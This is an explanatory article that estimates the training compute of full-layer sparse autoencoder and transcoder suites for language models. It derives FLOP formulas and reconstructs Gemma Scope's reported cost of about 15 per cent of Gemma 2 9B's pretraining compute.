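# What it costs to train sparse dictionaries on every layer of a language model

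## What a full suite is and which costs are counted

Sparse dictionaries are small neural networks that researchers train on a language model's internal activity to break it into parts a person can understand. One dictionary usually covers one place inside the model. A model has dozens of layers with several such places in each, so covering the whole model can take hundreds of dictionaries, and the computing cost can reach a noticeable fraction of the cost of training the model itself. This fraction depends on the model, the dictionaries and, more than one might expect, which costs are counted.

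### Where a dictionary reads, and what it computes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it carries a vector called the residual stream through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. Both take the residual stream as input and add their output back to it. The model's width, d, is the length of the residual stream vector, its depth, L, is the number of layers, and N is the number of weights.

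An activation is the vector that the model computes for one token at one point inside it, and a site is a place within each layer where researchers read activations. The three usual sites are the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after the layer. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) covered all three in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. Its attention activations were read just before attention's last linear map, where the vector is the joined outputs of all the attention heads, so its length can differ from d.

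The single numbers in an activation make poor units of study, because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, set out the usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis: a model represents more features than it has dimensions, each feature is a direction in the activation space, and only a few are present at any one token. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for those directions. It is a network with one hidden layer, and two equations define it:

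f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder (first line) turns an activation x into M numbers, most of them zero. The decoder (second line) rebuilds an approximation x̂ by adding up M learned directions, the columns of W_dec, each weighted by the corresponding number. A latent is one of these directions with its activation value. M is the dictionary size, and M divided by d is the expansion factor, e.

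The expansion factor matters for cost because the same M is a different multiple of the width on different models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses a set of dictionaries, each with 163,840 latents, for Alibaba's Qwen 3 models. Dividing by model width gives an expansion factor of 40 for Qwen3-8B, which has a width of 4,096, and 80 for Qwen3-1.7B, which is half as wide.

Sparsity comes from the function σ and from the training objective. Lieberum and colleagues minimise the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty of λ times the number of non-zero latents. The average of that number over tokens is L0, the standard measure of sparsity. The dictionaries of He and colleagues keep only the K largest latents for each token, which fixes L0 directly. A higher L0 makes the reconstruction more faithful but the description less sparse. Nobody has shown which setting is best, so developers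 often train several dictionaries that differ only in L0. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), for example, includes dictionaries with L0s of 50 and 100 for each of its five dense models.

A transcoder uses the same two equations as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing its own input. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2* that transcoders are attractive because, when attention patterns are held fixed, the direct connection between two transcoder latents is linear and its strength is much easier to work out. They also train skip transcoders, which add a linear path from input to output, and cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read at one layer and write to that layer and all later ones. "Sparse dictionary" here covers SAEs and all of these transcoders.

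### Why one model needs so many

A dictionary trained on the residual stream after layer 15 describes what the model represents at that point, but not how the model got there or what later layers do with the result. To trace a computation step by step, which is called circuit analysis, researchers need latents at each step, and therefore a dictionary for every layer and usually for several sites. Lieberum and colleagues consider this coverage essential for circuit analysis. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes one SAE per layer as the standard approach and notes that the cost compounds with depth.

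A full suite is a set of dictionaries that covers every layer at one or more sites. In Llama Scope, He and colleagues cover each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B with dictionaries for the three usual sites and a transcoder. Each of these four types comes in two sizes, making 32 × 4 × 2 = 256 dictionaries. Qwen-Scope uses only the residual stream, but it has two dictionaries for each layer of seven models, a calculated total of 544.

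Much of the earlier work on large models used very large dictionaries at a single layer. He et al. list Anthropic's dictionaries for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with 34 million latents, and OpenAI's for one late layer of GPT-4, with up to 16 million. All 256 dictionaries of Llama Scope together have about 21 million (calculated). So a suite that covers the whole model doesn't necessarily have more latents than a single-layer project.

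Smaller models also show the step up in effort. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) saved activations at one layer and trained a dictionary in under an hour on one GPU. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) describes a suite built for circuit tracing in the 12-layer GPT-2 Small. It has 12 dictionaries on attention outputs, 24 on the residual stream and 12 through the MLPs. Each SAE took 20 hours on an A100 GPU, which works out to about 960 GPU-hours for all 48 dictionaries if those through the MLPs took as long. Part of the difference comes from the amount of data, since each dictionary in the suite was trained on a billion tokens, compared with 5 to 50 million activations in the earlier work.

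Few groups train a full suite themselves. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) mostly uses transcoders that others trained for Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3, along with cross-layer transcoders for two small models.

### Counting in FLOP

GPU-hours depend on the chip and on how well the code uses it, so the usual unit for comparing projects is the FLOP. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication or addition.

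*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gives the reasoning behind the standard rule. When a model reads a token (the forward pass), each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the cost is about 2 FLOP per weight, or 2N per token. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how the loss changes with the weights and also how it changes with the activations. Each of those costs about as much as the forward pass. That makes 6N per training token, and for a model pretrained on T_pre tokens:

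pretraining FLOP ≈ 6 × N × T_pre

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) uses the same rule and estimates N as 12 × L × d² for a transformer of the shape that was standard at the time.

The figures in this example are calculated, not measured. For a model shaped like GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers of width 768, N is 12 × 12 × 768², or about 85 million. If its developer trains it on 10 billion tokens, a round number chosen for illustration, pretraining takes 6 × 85 million × 10 billion, or 5.1 × 10^18 FLOP. Collecting activations over 1 billion tokens needs only the forward pass, which takes 2 × 85 million × 1 billion, or 1.7 × 10^17 FLOP. That is one thirtieth of the pretraining compute, because it processes a tenth as many tokens and uses a third as much compute per token.

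The rule from Kaplan and colleagues leaves out the embedding weights, which turn tokens into vectors, and the part of the attention cost that grows with the length of the text. That part is small as long as d is well above a twelfth of the length. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) includes both the attention term and the cost of turning the last vector into a prediction over the vocabulary. With a context of 1,024 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,257, this fuller formula raises the forward cost of the small example model by 57 per cent, but that of a model with 32 layers of width 4,096 by only about 5 per cent (both figures calculated here). So 6N is accurate enough for models of several billion weights but rough for tiny ones. The factor of 6 is still current practice. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) uses it with a parameter count that allows for three weight matrices in each MLP, where the 2020 estimate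 had two.

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its weights, so N must count only the weights active for one token, as *Hugging Carbon* (2026) specifies. Two of the seven models in Qwen-Scope are of this kind. One of them, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has about 30 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion for each token, so the full count would overstate its pretraining compute about tenfold.

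### What goes on the bill

A suite has these costs:

1. Running the model over text to produce activations, at 2N FLOP per token. One run can serve every layer and site if the team saves the results.
2. Storing those activations, unless the team regenerates them each time. Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes.
3. Training each dictionary, forward and backward, at a cost per token that grows with M × d.
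4. Repeating that training for each size and each sparsity setting, at every site in every layer.
5. Storing the finished weights. One dictionary in the GPT-2 Small suite has about 38 million; all 48 have 1.8 billion, some 21 times as many as the model they describe, embeddings aside (arithmetic).

Storage costs money and disk space but almost no FLOP, so it needs an account of its own.

A suite can include many dictionaries for the same layer, so the total is easy to underestimate. Lieberum and colleagues speak of more than 400 SAEs, but they released over 2,000 if each sparsity level is counted separately. McDougall and colleagues list two sizes and two sparsity targets for every layer. If they trained every combination, that works out to 12 SAEs per layer across three sites, plus 8 transcoders, since each comes with and without the skip path. Repeating all of these for the chat-tuned model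 would bring the total to 40 per layer, not counting the extra sizes at selected layers or the multi-layer dictionaries. Training the chat versions takes less compute than the count suggests, because they start from the base model's finished dictionaries.

Published totals are less detailed. Lieberum and colleagues give a single figure, over 20 per cent of GPT-3's training compute, without a breakdown. They also mention hyperparameter sweeps across several layers and sites, and the convenience of being able to retrain SAEs at will. It is unclear whether the total includes sweeps, retraining or failed runs. McDougall and colleagues give no total in either FLOP or tokens.

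Leaving out evaluation probably makes little difference to the total cost. In the language-model experiments of *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), training one SAE took around 24 hours and evaluating it took 10 minutes, which is under 1 per cent of the training time. Evaluation can still add up over a full suite. He et al. evaluate on 50 million tokens, and one of their measures requires running the language model with the dictionary's reconstruction in place of the real activation. Doing this separately for 256 dictionaries would mean running 12.8 billion tokens through the model.

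Labelling could be a much larger one. A trained latent has no description until a person or another language model reads the text that activates it and proposes one. He et al. had GPT-4o do this from the 20 strongest examples for each latent, for 128 latents in each of three of their dictionaries. That is 384 latents out of some 21 million (arithmetic). Labelling the rest would take millions of calls to a second model, which a count of training FLOP would not include.

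### What the suite is compared with

The compute ratio, R, is the FLOP spent on training the suite divided by the FLOP spent on pretraining the model, 6 × N × T_pre. This denominator is a convention, and other reasonable choices give quite different percentages. Lieberum and colleagues report that their suite used over 20 per cent of GPT-3's training compute. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), the announcement of the release, reports that the same suite used about 15 per cent of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B, "excluding compute for generating distillation labels".

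The exclusion refers to distillation, in which a small model learns to match the predictions of a larger one. Google's *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* describes Gemma 2 2B as trained this way. The larger model also has to process the training text, which takes 2 FLOP per weight per token. Suppose, as an invented example, that the small model has N weights and the larger one has 3N. The larger model's forward passes then take 2 × 3N = 6N FLOP per token, as much as training the small model. Counting the compute for these predictions would double the denominator and halve the ratio. There are arguments for both counting it and leaving it out. Producing the predictions was part of the compute needed to get that model, but a developer who already has them on disk can train a second model on them without producing them again.

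Post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant or a reasoning model, raises the same question. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts pretraining compute as 6NT and reinforcement learning separately. For each token generated during reinforcement learning, it counts a forward pass to generate the token, a forward pass through a reference model, and a full training step. If the reference model is the same size, that comes to 10N per token (2N + 2N + 6N), compared with 6N in pretraining. For a model with a long reinforcement-learning stage, leaving this out would overstate the suite's compute relative to the finished model's.

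The developer's experiments, such as small trial models, abandoned runs and tests of data mixtures, are also part of a model's cost, in the same sense that failed dictionaries are part of a suite's. A ratio of the two costs should include both the experiments and the failed dictionaries, or neither.

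## The training compute of one dictionary and of a whole suite

The 6N rule for language models also applies to dictionaries, because they too consist almost entirely of matrix multiplications. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token for both the suite and the model. So R is roughly the ratio of the suite's weights to the model's weights, times the ratio of dictionary training tokens to pretraining tokens. The next steps are to count the dictionaries' weights and check how accurate the factor of 6 is in a network where nearly every latent is zero.

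### One dictionary, one token

An SAE's encoder and decoder matrices each have M × d weights, for a total of 2dM. The biases add very little. With 131,072 latents ("131K") and activations of length 3,584, the matrices have 940 million weights, and there are about 135,000 biases (calculated). At 6 FLOP per weight, training takes 12dM FLOP per token. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) uses the same rule and lists the six computations in a training step. Each takes about 2dM FLOP per token if the chip also does all the multiplications by zero. The FLOP counts below (calculated) are for k active latents and a batch of B tokens.

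| Computation | What it gives | Dense cost per token | Cost if zeros are skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder forward pass | A value for each of the M latents | 2dM | 2dM |
| Decoder forward pass | The reconstruction | 2dM | 2dk |
| Decoder gradient | The update to the decoder weights | 2dM | 2dk |
| Latent gradient | The effect of each latent on the loss | 2dM | 2dk |
| Encoder gradient | The update to the encoder weights | 2dM | 2dk |
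| Pre-bias gradient | The effect of the encoder's input on the loss | 2dM | 2dM/B |
| Total | | 12dM | 2dM + 8dk + 2dM/B |

Training a layer in the middle of a deep network includes computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's input, because the earlier layers need that gradient for their own updates. A dictionary has no earlier layers to train, and its input is fixed data, so a developer can skip this step and reduce the compute to 10dM. However, many SAEs subtract a learned bias from the activation before encoding it, and learning that bias requires the same gradient. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid most of this computation. Because the bias is the same for every token, they sum the gradients over the whole batch first and multiply by the encoder weights once. The calculations below use 12dM unless otherwise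 stated.

The table omits a few smaller uses of compute. The optimiser updates each weight once per batch, which adds negligible arithmetic when a batch contains thousands of tokens. Gao and colleagues add an auxiliary loss to revive dead latents, which have stopped activating on any input, and estimate that this adds about 10 per cent to the compute.

Under the dense rule, dead latents take as much training compute as live ones. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of enforcing sparsity in cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3-8B. At the end of training, 41 per cent of latents were dead with JumpReLU, which keeps a latent only if it exceeds a learned threshold, compared with about 3 per cent with methods that keep a fixed number of the largest latents. At equal training FLOP, the JumpReLU run used about 1.6 times as much compute per live latent (calculated).

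### From one dictionary to the suite

If every dictionary has the same size and sees the same number of tokens, the suite's cost is the cost of one dictionary times the number of dictionaries:

suite FLOP ≈ L × s × r × 12dM × T_S

A suite with several dictionary sizes needs one such term for each size. To get the ratio, divide by the pretraining compute, 6 × N × T_pre, and put in the estimate N ≈ 12Ld² from Kaplan and colleagues:

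R ≈ (L × s × r × 12dM × T_S) / (6 × 12Ld² × T_pre) = s × r × e × T_S / (6 × T_pre)

Depth cancels because each added layer increases the model's weights and the number of dictionaries in the same proportion. One factor of d cancels too, and dividing M by the other gives the expansion factor, e = M/d. The two 12s also cancel, but only by coincidence, since one counts FLOP in a dictionary's training step and the other counts weights in a transformer layer. That leaves the number of dictionaries per layer (s × r), the expansion factor, and the number of tokens used to train each dictionary as a share of the pretraining token count. How R changes as models grow depends on how developers choose these three quantities.

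A layer of the standard shape has 12d² weights and a dictionary with expansion factor e has 2ed², so the dictionary is e/6 times the size of its layer. The two are the same size when e is 6. Most published suites use a much larger factor, so each dictionary is several times larger than its layer. R stays low only because dictionaries train on far fewer tokens than the model did.

The formula also applies to ordinary transcoders, since an MLP's input and output both have length d. A skip transcoder has an extra d × d matrix, which increases the weight count by a fraction 1/(2e), or 1.4 per cent at an expansion factor of 37 (calculated).

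The formula doesn't hold for cross-layer transcoders, because each layer's latents need a separate decoder for that layer and for every later one. The number of decoder matrices therefore grows with the square of the depth. Zhuo and colleagues trained theirs on a 36-layer model of width 4,096, with 32,768 latents per layer. It has 36 encoder matrices and 666 decoder matrices, or 94 billion weights in all, compared with 9.7 billion for 36 ordinary transcoders of the same size (all matrix and weight counts are calculated).

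### A worked example: Gemma 2 9B

The example here is a suite with one 131K dictionary for each of the three usual sites in every layer of Gemma 2 9B, at a single sparsity setting. Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries of this size on 8 billion tokens each. Google's technical report, *Gemma 2* (2024), gives the model's width as 3,584, its depth as 42 layers and its pretraining data as 8 trillion tokens. All the ratios below are calculated from these published figures.

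The expansion factor is 131,072 / 3,584, or about 36.6, and the token ratio is one in a thousand. So the short formula gives:

R ≈ 3 × 1 × 36.6 × 0.001 / 6 ≈ 1.8 per cent

Using the model's true dimensions lowers this to about 1.3 per cent. Three factors account for the difference, and not all of them lower the figure.

The largest is the shape of the MLP. For 42 layers of width 3,584, the estimate 12Ld² gives 6.5 billion weights, while the report lists 8.3 billion without embeddings. Kaplan and colleagues assumed an MLP with two matrices and a hidden layer four times the model's width, which gives 8d² weights. Gemma 2's MLP has a third matrix for its gate. The report gives a feedforward dimension of 28,672, and the weights add up exactly to the published total if that figure is the combined width of two matrices of 14,336 each. The MLP then has 12d² weights, 50 per cent more than Kaplan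 and colleagues assumed. Attention has slightly fewer weights than standard, 3.4d² instead of 4d², because pairs of attention heads share some of them. Using the reported 8.3 billion weights lowers R from 1.8 to 1.4 per cent.

The model has 16 attention heads of size 256, so the joined head outputs that Lieberum and colleagues trained on have length 4,096, not 3,584. A third of the dictionaries are therefore 14 per cent larger than in the short formula, which brings R back up to 1.5 per cent.

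The embedding matrix adds another 918 million weights, for a vocabulary of about 256,000 entries. Looking up a token's vector takes almost no compute, but Gemma 2 uses the same matrix again at the end to score every possible next token, which is a full matrix multiplication. The compute count should therefore include these weights, which bring N to 9.2 billion and R to 1.3 per cent.

The 126 dictionaries together have 124 billion weights, about 13 times as many as the model, and each trains on a thousandth as many tokens as the model did. Training the whole suite takes 6.0 × 10^21 FLOP, compared with 4.4 × 10^23 for pretraining the model.

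The 1.3 per cent is still slightly too high, because 6N leaves out the part of attention compute that depends on context length. At Gemma 2's full context of 8,192 tokens, that part would add somewhat over a tenth to the pretraining compute, lowering R to about 1.2 per cent. Counting distillation would lower R further. Each additional sparsity setting at this size adds another 1.3 per cent, so a suite like Gemma Scope can reach a total many times higher.

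The short formula is good enough for quick estimates. It was off by about a third here, while the choice of r alone can change the estimate severalfold.

### Checking the rule against a measured step

Lieberum and colleagues report that one batch of 4,096 activations took 45 milliseconds for a 131K dictionary on eight TPUv3 chips, which are Google's AI accelerators, at about 50.8 per cent utilisation. Utilisation is the FLOP that a step needs in theory, divided by the FLOP the chips could do in that time at peak speed. Google Cloud's *TPU v3* page lists a peak of 123 trillion FLOP per second per chip, so eight chips could do 4.4 × 10^13 FLOP in 45 milliseconds.

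For activations of length 3,584, a step takes 2.3 × 10^13 FLOP under the 12dM rule, or 52 per cent of that peak. With 10dM it would be 43 per cent (both calculated), so only 12dM fits the reported figure at this length. But Lieberum and colleagues don't specify the site. If they timed an attention dictionary, with activations of length 4,096, 12dM gives 60 per cent and 10dM gives 50. Length 3,584 with 12dM seems likelier, since two of the three sites have that length and 12dM is the usual convention, but the timing can't show which reading is correct.

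Utilisation also depends on how FLOPs are counted, so the agreement is stronger evidence of how Lieberum and colleagues counted operations than of how many the chips carried out. The counting method matters because their published totals probably use it too.

Multiplying the number of steps by the step time gives the training compute in chip-hours, without a rule for estimating FLOPs. Eight billion tokens in batches of 4,096 make about 1.95 million steps. At 45 milliseconds each, these take 24.4 hours on eight TPUv3 chips, or about 195 chip-hours per dictionary. Training one dictionary for each of the 126 combinations of layer and site takes about 24,600 chip-hours, or slightly more if the wider attention dictionaries take proportionally longer. Google pretrained Gemma 2 9B on 4,096 chips of the next generation, TPUv4. The same number of TPUv3 chips would supply that many chip-hours in about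 six hours. The step counts, times and chip-hours here are all calculated, except for the 45-millisecond step time.

### What sparsity saves in arithmetic

Most of the computation in a dense training step is wasted. If 100 of 131,072 latents are active, the decoder multiplies more than 99.9 per cent of its weights by zero. Gao and colleagues wrote GPU routines, called kernels, that skip these multiplications. Their decoder adds up only the columns of the active latents. The gradients for the decoder, the latents and the encoder also involve only the active latents.

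The encoder's forward pass has to stay dense, because the largest latents can't be identified until all of them have been computed. The total then falls towards 2dM, a sixth of the dense total, and Gao and colleagues give the same limit of 6x. Real suites can in theory get very close to this limit: with 131,072 latents and 100 active, the remaining terms add well under 1 per cent to 2dM (calculated). In the Gemma 2 9B example, the full saving would reduce R from 1.3 per cent to about 0.2 per cent (calculated).

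That leaves the encoder as the bottleneck. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that most earlier optimisation work focused on the decoder. Mudide and colleagues reduce the encoder's compute by splitting the dictionary into several smaller "expert" SAEs. A small router picks one expert for each activation, and only that expert's encoder runs. With n experts, the compute per token is 6 × (dn + 2dM/n), where the first term is the router's compute.

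They describe a reduction of up to 128 times with 128 experts, treating the router as negligible. The router is a negligible share of all the weights, but not of the weights in use. For their dictionaries of 24,576 latents on GPT-2 Small, the router accounts for a quarter of the remaining arithmetic with 128 experts, so the formula gives a reduction of 96 times (calculated).

Using experts also reduces quality somewhat. Mudide and colleagues found that their design could often match an ordinary SAE's reconstruction error with about a tenth of the compute, but did worse at the same number of latents, partly because different experts learn copies of the same latent. The drop in quality was small on the residual stream and much larger elsewhere. When they replaced GPT-2's MLP output at layer 2 with its reconstruction, the model kept 89 per cent of its predictive performance with an ordinary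 SAE, but only 70 per cent with eight experts. This is a serious drawback for circuit analysis, which usually needs dictionaries at the MLP and attention sites and therefore has the most to train.

### Why the time falls by less

A chip must fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them, and fetching is often slower. According to Google Cloud, a TPUv3 chip reads 900 gigabytes per second, so at full speed it can do about 137 FLOP in the time it takes to read one byte (calculated). Dense multiplication suits such a chip because it uses each fetched weight for every token in the batch. A sparse decoder fetches the columns that one token needs, uses them once, and then fetches different ones for the next token.

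With 100 active latents out of 131,072, a sparse decoder's forward pass needs about 1,300 times less arithmetic than a dense one. But if the chip has to fetch each column again for every token, at four bytes per weight, the pass is at most about five times faster on a TPUv3. Both figures are calculated. Reusing columns between tokens would raise that limit.

Zhuo and colleagues timed the training of their cross-layer transcoder on 128 GPUs. Their baseline took 1.03 seconds per step and their fastest sparse version took 0.36, a speedup of 2.9 times. The saving in arithmetic could be much larger. Nearly all the weights of a cross-layer transcoder are in its decoders, so with 36 layers, skipping the decoders' zeros would cut the arithmetic almost twentyfold even if the encoders stayed fully dense (calculated). Much of the measured speedup didn't depend on skipping zeros. A version that still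 did the full dense multiplication, and only changed how the GPUs divided up the weights and exchanged results, was already 1.9 times faster than the baseline because it reduced memory traffic and communication.

They took these timings at the final sparsity, with 360 active latents per token across all layers. Training starts with 3,600 and reaches 360 about a quarter of the way through, so the speedup is smaller in the early steps. JumpReLU, which Gemma Scope uses, is harder to speed up this way because the number of active latents varies from token to token. Zhuo and colleagues mention earlier software that tracks this number during training and switches to sparse decoding once it is low enough.

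Small batches also waste time, probably because each step has to read and update every weight however few activations are in the batch. In *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025), a training step with sparse kernels took 10.5 milliseconds for 64 activations of length 2,304, with 65,536 latents. That is 0.16 milliseconds per activation if the step ran on a single GPU. The dense step in Gemma Scope took 0.09 chip-milliseconds per activation, for a dictionary with three times as many weights (calculated). The comparison is rough because the hardware differs. Merging the loss calculation into the decoder's kernel made the sparse step only 5 per cent faster.

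Memory and data supply also limit training. Gao and colleagues found that much of the memory was taken up by the values of all M latents before selection, which the encoder must compute for every token. They still consider their systems work essential, and estimate that a naive implementation could be ten times slower at their largest scales. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues needed to read more than 1 GiB per second from disk to keep one training run on Gemma 2 9B supplied with data. If sparse kernels had made the 45-millisecond step six times faster, each run would have needed about 7 GiB per second (calculated), and without faster disks the chips would have spent much of the saved time waiting for data.

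## Where Gemma Scope's 15 per cent comes from

Gemma Scope is a good test of the 12dM rule because Lieberum and colleagues published both a compute total and a list of the dictionaries they trained. They didn't list how many sparsity settings each dictionary has, but the files Google released on Hugging Face supply most of those numbers. Applying the rule to all of them gives 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 14.9 per cent of the compute for pretraining Gemma 2 9B (calculated), compared with a published figure of about 15 per cent. Covering the 9B model once accounts for less than a tenth of this total. Most of the rest went on training the same dictionaries again at other sparsity settings, and on a few very wide ones.

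### What the suite contains

The core of the suite covers the three usual sites in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, with two dictionary sizes at each site. Lieberum and colleagues added several smaller sets, most on the residual stream at a few layers. The table follows the full list on the release page, with layers numbered from zero.

| Set | Model | Sites and layers | Latents | Tokens per dictionary |
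|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 2B | Three sites, all 26 layers | 16K and 65K | 4 and 8 billion |
| Core | 9B | Three sites, all 42 layers | 16K and 131K | 4 and 8 billion |
| Transcoders | 2B | MLP, all 26 layers | 16K | 4 billion |
| Ladder of sizes | 2B | Residual stream, layer 12 | 32K, 131K, 262K, 524K | 8 billion |
| Ladder of sizes | 9B | Residual stream, layer 20 | 32K, 65K, 262K, 524K | 8 billion |
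| Widest | 2B | Residual stream, layers 5, 12, 19 | 1M | 16 billion |
| Widest | 9B | Residual stream, layers 9, 20, 31 | 1M | 16 billion |
| Largest model | 27B | Residual stream, layers 10, 22, 34 | 131K | 8 billion |
| Chat-tuned | 9B | Residual stream, layers 9, 20, 31 | 16K and 131K | 4 and 8 billion |

The ladders are for studying feature splitting, in which one latent in a small dictionary seems to split into several more specialised latents in a larger one. Together with the core dictionaries at the same layer, each ladder runs from 16K to 524K latents, doubling at each step. The chat-tuned set is for checking how well dictionaries trained on a base model work on the chat model made from it.

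The core has 78 combinations of layer and site for the 2B model and 126 for the 9B model. With two dictionary sizes for each combination, that makes 408 dictionaries, consistent with the "more than 400" that Lieberum and colleagues report. Together they have 25 million latents, and the six 1M dictionaries bring the total to 31 million. The published count of more than 30 million latents therefore seems to include the widest dictionaries but to count each dictionary at only one sparsity setting. All the numbers in this paragraph except the two published counts are calculated.

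The compute total can't be on the same basis. Training every dictionary in the table at a single sparsity setting takes 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 2.7 per cent of the 9B model's pretraining compute (calculated). To get near 15 per cent, the total has to include the repeated runs at different sparsities, which bring the number of released dictionaries to over 2,000.

### Two percentages for the same compute

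Lieberum and colleagues put Gemma Scope's total compute at over 20 per cent of GPT-3's training compute and about 15 per cent of Gemma 2 9B's. The two figures agree when converted to FLOP.

GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. At 6 FLOP per weight per token, training took 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth of which is 6.3 × 10^22. Pretraining Gemma 2 9B took 4.44 × 10^23 FLOP, as in the earlier worked example, 15 per cent of which is 6.7 × 10^22. If "about 15 per cent" covers anything that rounds to 15, the suite used between 6.4 and 6.9 × 10^22 FLOP, or 20.4 to 21.8 per cent of GPT-3's compute. These totals and percentages are calculated.

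Fifteen per cent of Gemma 2 9B's training compute is more than 20 per cent of GPT-3's. Gemma 2 9B has 9 billion weights, about a nineteenth of GPT-3's 175 billion, but it trained on 27 times as many tokens, so it took more compute overall.

Lieberum and colleagues probably included the embedding weights when they calculated Gemma 2 9B's pretraining compute. Without those weights, 15 per cent of that compute would be 6.0 × 10^22 FLOP, or 19 per cent of GPT-3's (calculated), which is less than the "over 20" per cent they report. But they wrote "about" 15 per cent, so they may have left the weights out.

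The 15 per cent excludes the compute used to produce distillation labels. *Gemma 2* mentions a "target distillation from 27B to 9B", which suggests that the 27B model was the teacher. If it processed all 8 trillion tokens, its forward passes took about 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP, almost exactly as much as training the 9B model. Including them would lower the suite's share from 15 per cent to about 7.6 per cent (both calculated).

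### Counting the sparsity settings

Google put each dictionary in a folder named after its L0, so counting folders gives the number of sparsity settings. In *gemma-scope-9b-pt-res*, which holds the residual-stream dictionaries for the 9B model, layer 36 has six dictionaries at the 131K size, with L0s of 10, 17, 30, 51, 93 and 180. *gemma-scope-9b-pt-mlp* has six for the MLP output at layer 28, with L0s from 15 to 425. For attention, the layer 9 folder in *gemma-scope-9b-pt-att* takes up 28.5 GB, which matches the size of six 131K dictionaries and five 16K ones at four bytes per weight (calculated).

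The 2B model's folders have five settings for each of its two core sizes: 65K on the residual stream after layer 16, in Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res*, and 16K on the MLP output at layer 22, in *gemma-scope-2b-pt-mlp*. *gemma-scope-27b-pt-res* has six settings at layer 22. The chat-tuned model has five 131K dictionaries at layer 31, in *gemma-scope-9b-it-res*, and five 16K dictionaries at layer 9.

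The number of dictionaries varies, and Google lists eight at 131K for layer 20 of the 9B model, some with similar L0s, such as 53 and 62. This is probably because layer 20 belongs to both the core and the ladder, and the ladder needed the same sparsity penalties at every size. The two extra runs would use only 0.02 per cent as much compute as pretraining the model (calculated).

If other layers follow these examples, the core has 126 × 11 + 78 × 10 = 2,166 dictionaries. That fits the published "over 2,000", but so would the 2,040 dictionaries that would result from using five settings everywhere.

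The number of settings for the 1M dictionaries is the least certain input. Lieberum and colleagues say they used a different range of sparsity penalties for these than for the ladder, so there must be more than one. The total below uses an assumed five settings each for the 1M dictionaries, the transcoders and the ladders. The guess is safer for the ladders because Google has at least five for the 262K dictionary on the 2B model.

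### Adding up the runs

The first row of the table starts from the earlier worked example, where training one 131K dictionary at every site and layer of the 9B model takes 5.95 × 10^21 FLOP per sparsity setting. The other rows use the same 12dM rule. All FLOP figures and percentages in the table are calculated. An asterisk marks an assumed number of settings.

| Set | Dictionaries per setting | 10^20 FLOP per setting | Settings | 10^20 FLOP in total | Share of 9B pretraining |
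|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B core, 131K | 126 | 59.5 | 6 | 357.2 | 8.1% |
| 9B core, 16K | 126 | 3.7 | 5 | 18.6 | 0.4% |
| 2B core, 65K | 78 | 10.9 | 5 | 54.4 | 1.2% |
| 2B core, 16K | 78 | 1.4 | 5 | 6.8 | 0.2% |
| 2B transcoders, 16K | 26 | 0.5 | 5* | 2.4 | 0.1% |
| 9B, 1M | 3 | 21.6 | 5* | 108.2 | 2.4% |
| 2B, 1M | 3 | 13.9 | 5* | 69.6 | 1.6% |
| Both ladders | 8 | 5.1 | 5* | 25.7 | 0.6% |
| 27B, 131K | 3 | 1.7 | 6 | 10.4 | 0.2% |
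| Chat-tuned 9B | 6 | 1.4 | 5 | 7.2 | 0.2% |
| Total (before rounding) | 457 | 119.9 | | 660.5 | 14.9% |

The total also comes to 21 per cent of GPT-3's compute (calculated), so it fits both published figures.

The match is closer than the inputs justify. With three settings for the 1M dictionaries instead of five, the total would be 13.3 per cent of the 9B model's pretraining compute, and with six it would be 15.7. Counting 10dM per token instead of 12dM would give 12.4 per cent (all calculated). Errors in these assumptions could cancel out. Still, given the reconstruction, the compute used to train the released dictionaries is unlikely to be, say, half or double the published total.

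The suite would have taken about 290,000 TPUv3 chip-hours if every run had been as efficient as the step that Lieberum and colleagues timed. Most of the runs used groups of eight TPUv3 chips. One such group would have needed about four years to train the whole suite, and 4,096 chips would have needed about three days. These calculated times are approximate because some of the widest dictionaries were trained on newer TPUv5p chips.

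### What the compute paid for

A pass here means training dictionaries of both core sizes, 16K and 131K, at every site and layer of a model, at one sparsity setting. One pass over the 9B model takes 6.3 × 10^21 FLOP, or 1.4 per cent of its pretraining compute. Nearly all of this is for the 131K dictionaries. The 126 smaller ones take 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP, so a team that wanted only 16K dictionaries could cover the whole model with less than 0.1 per cent of its pretraining compute. All of these figures are calculated.

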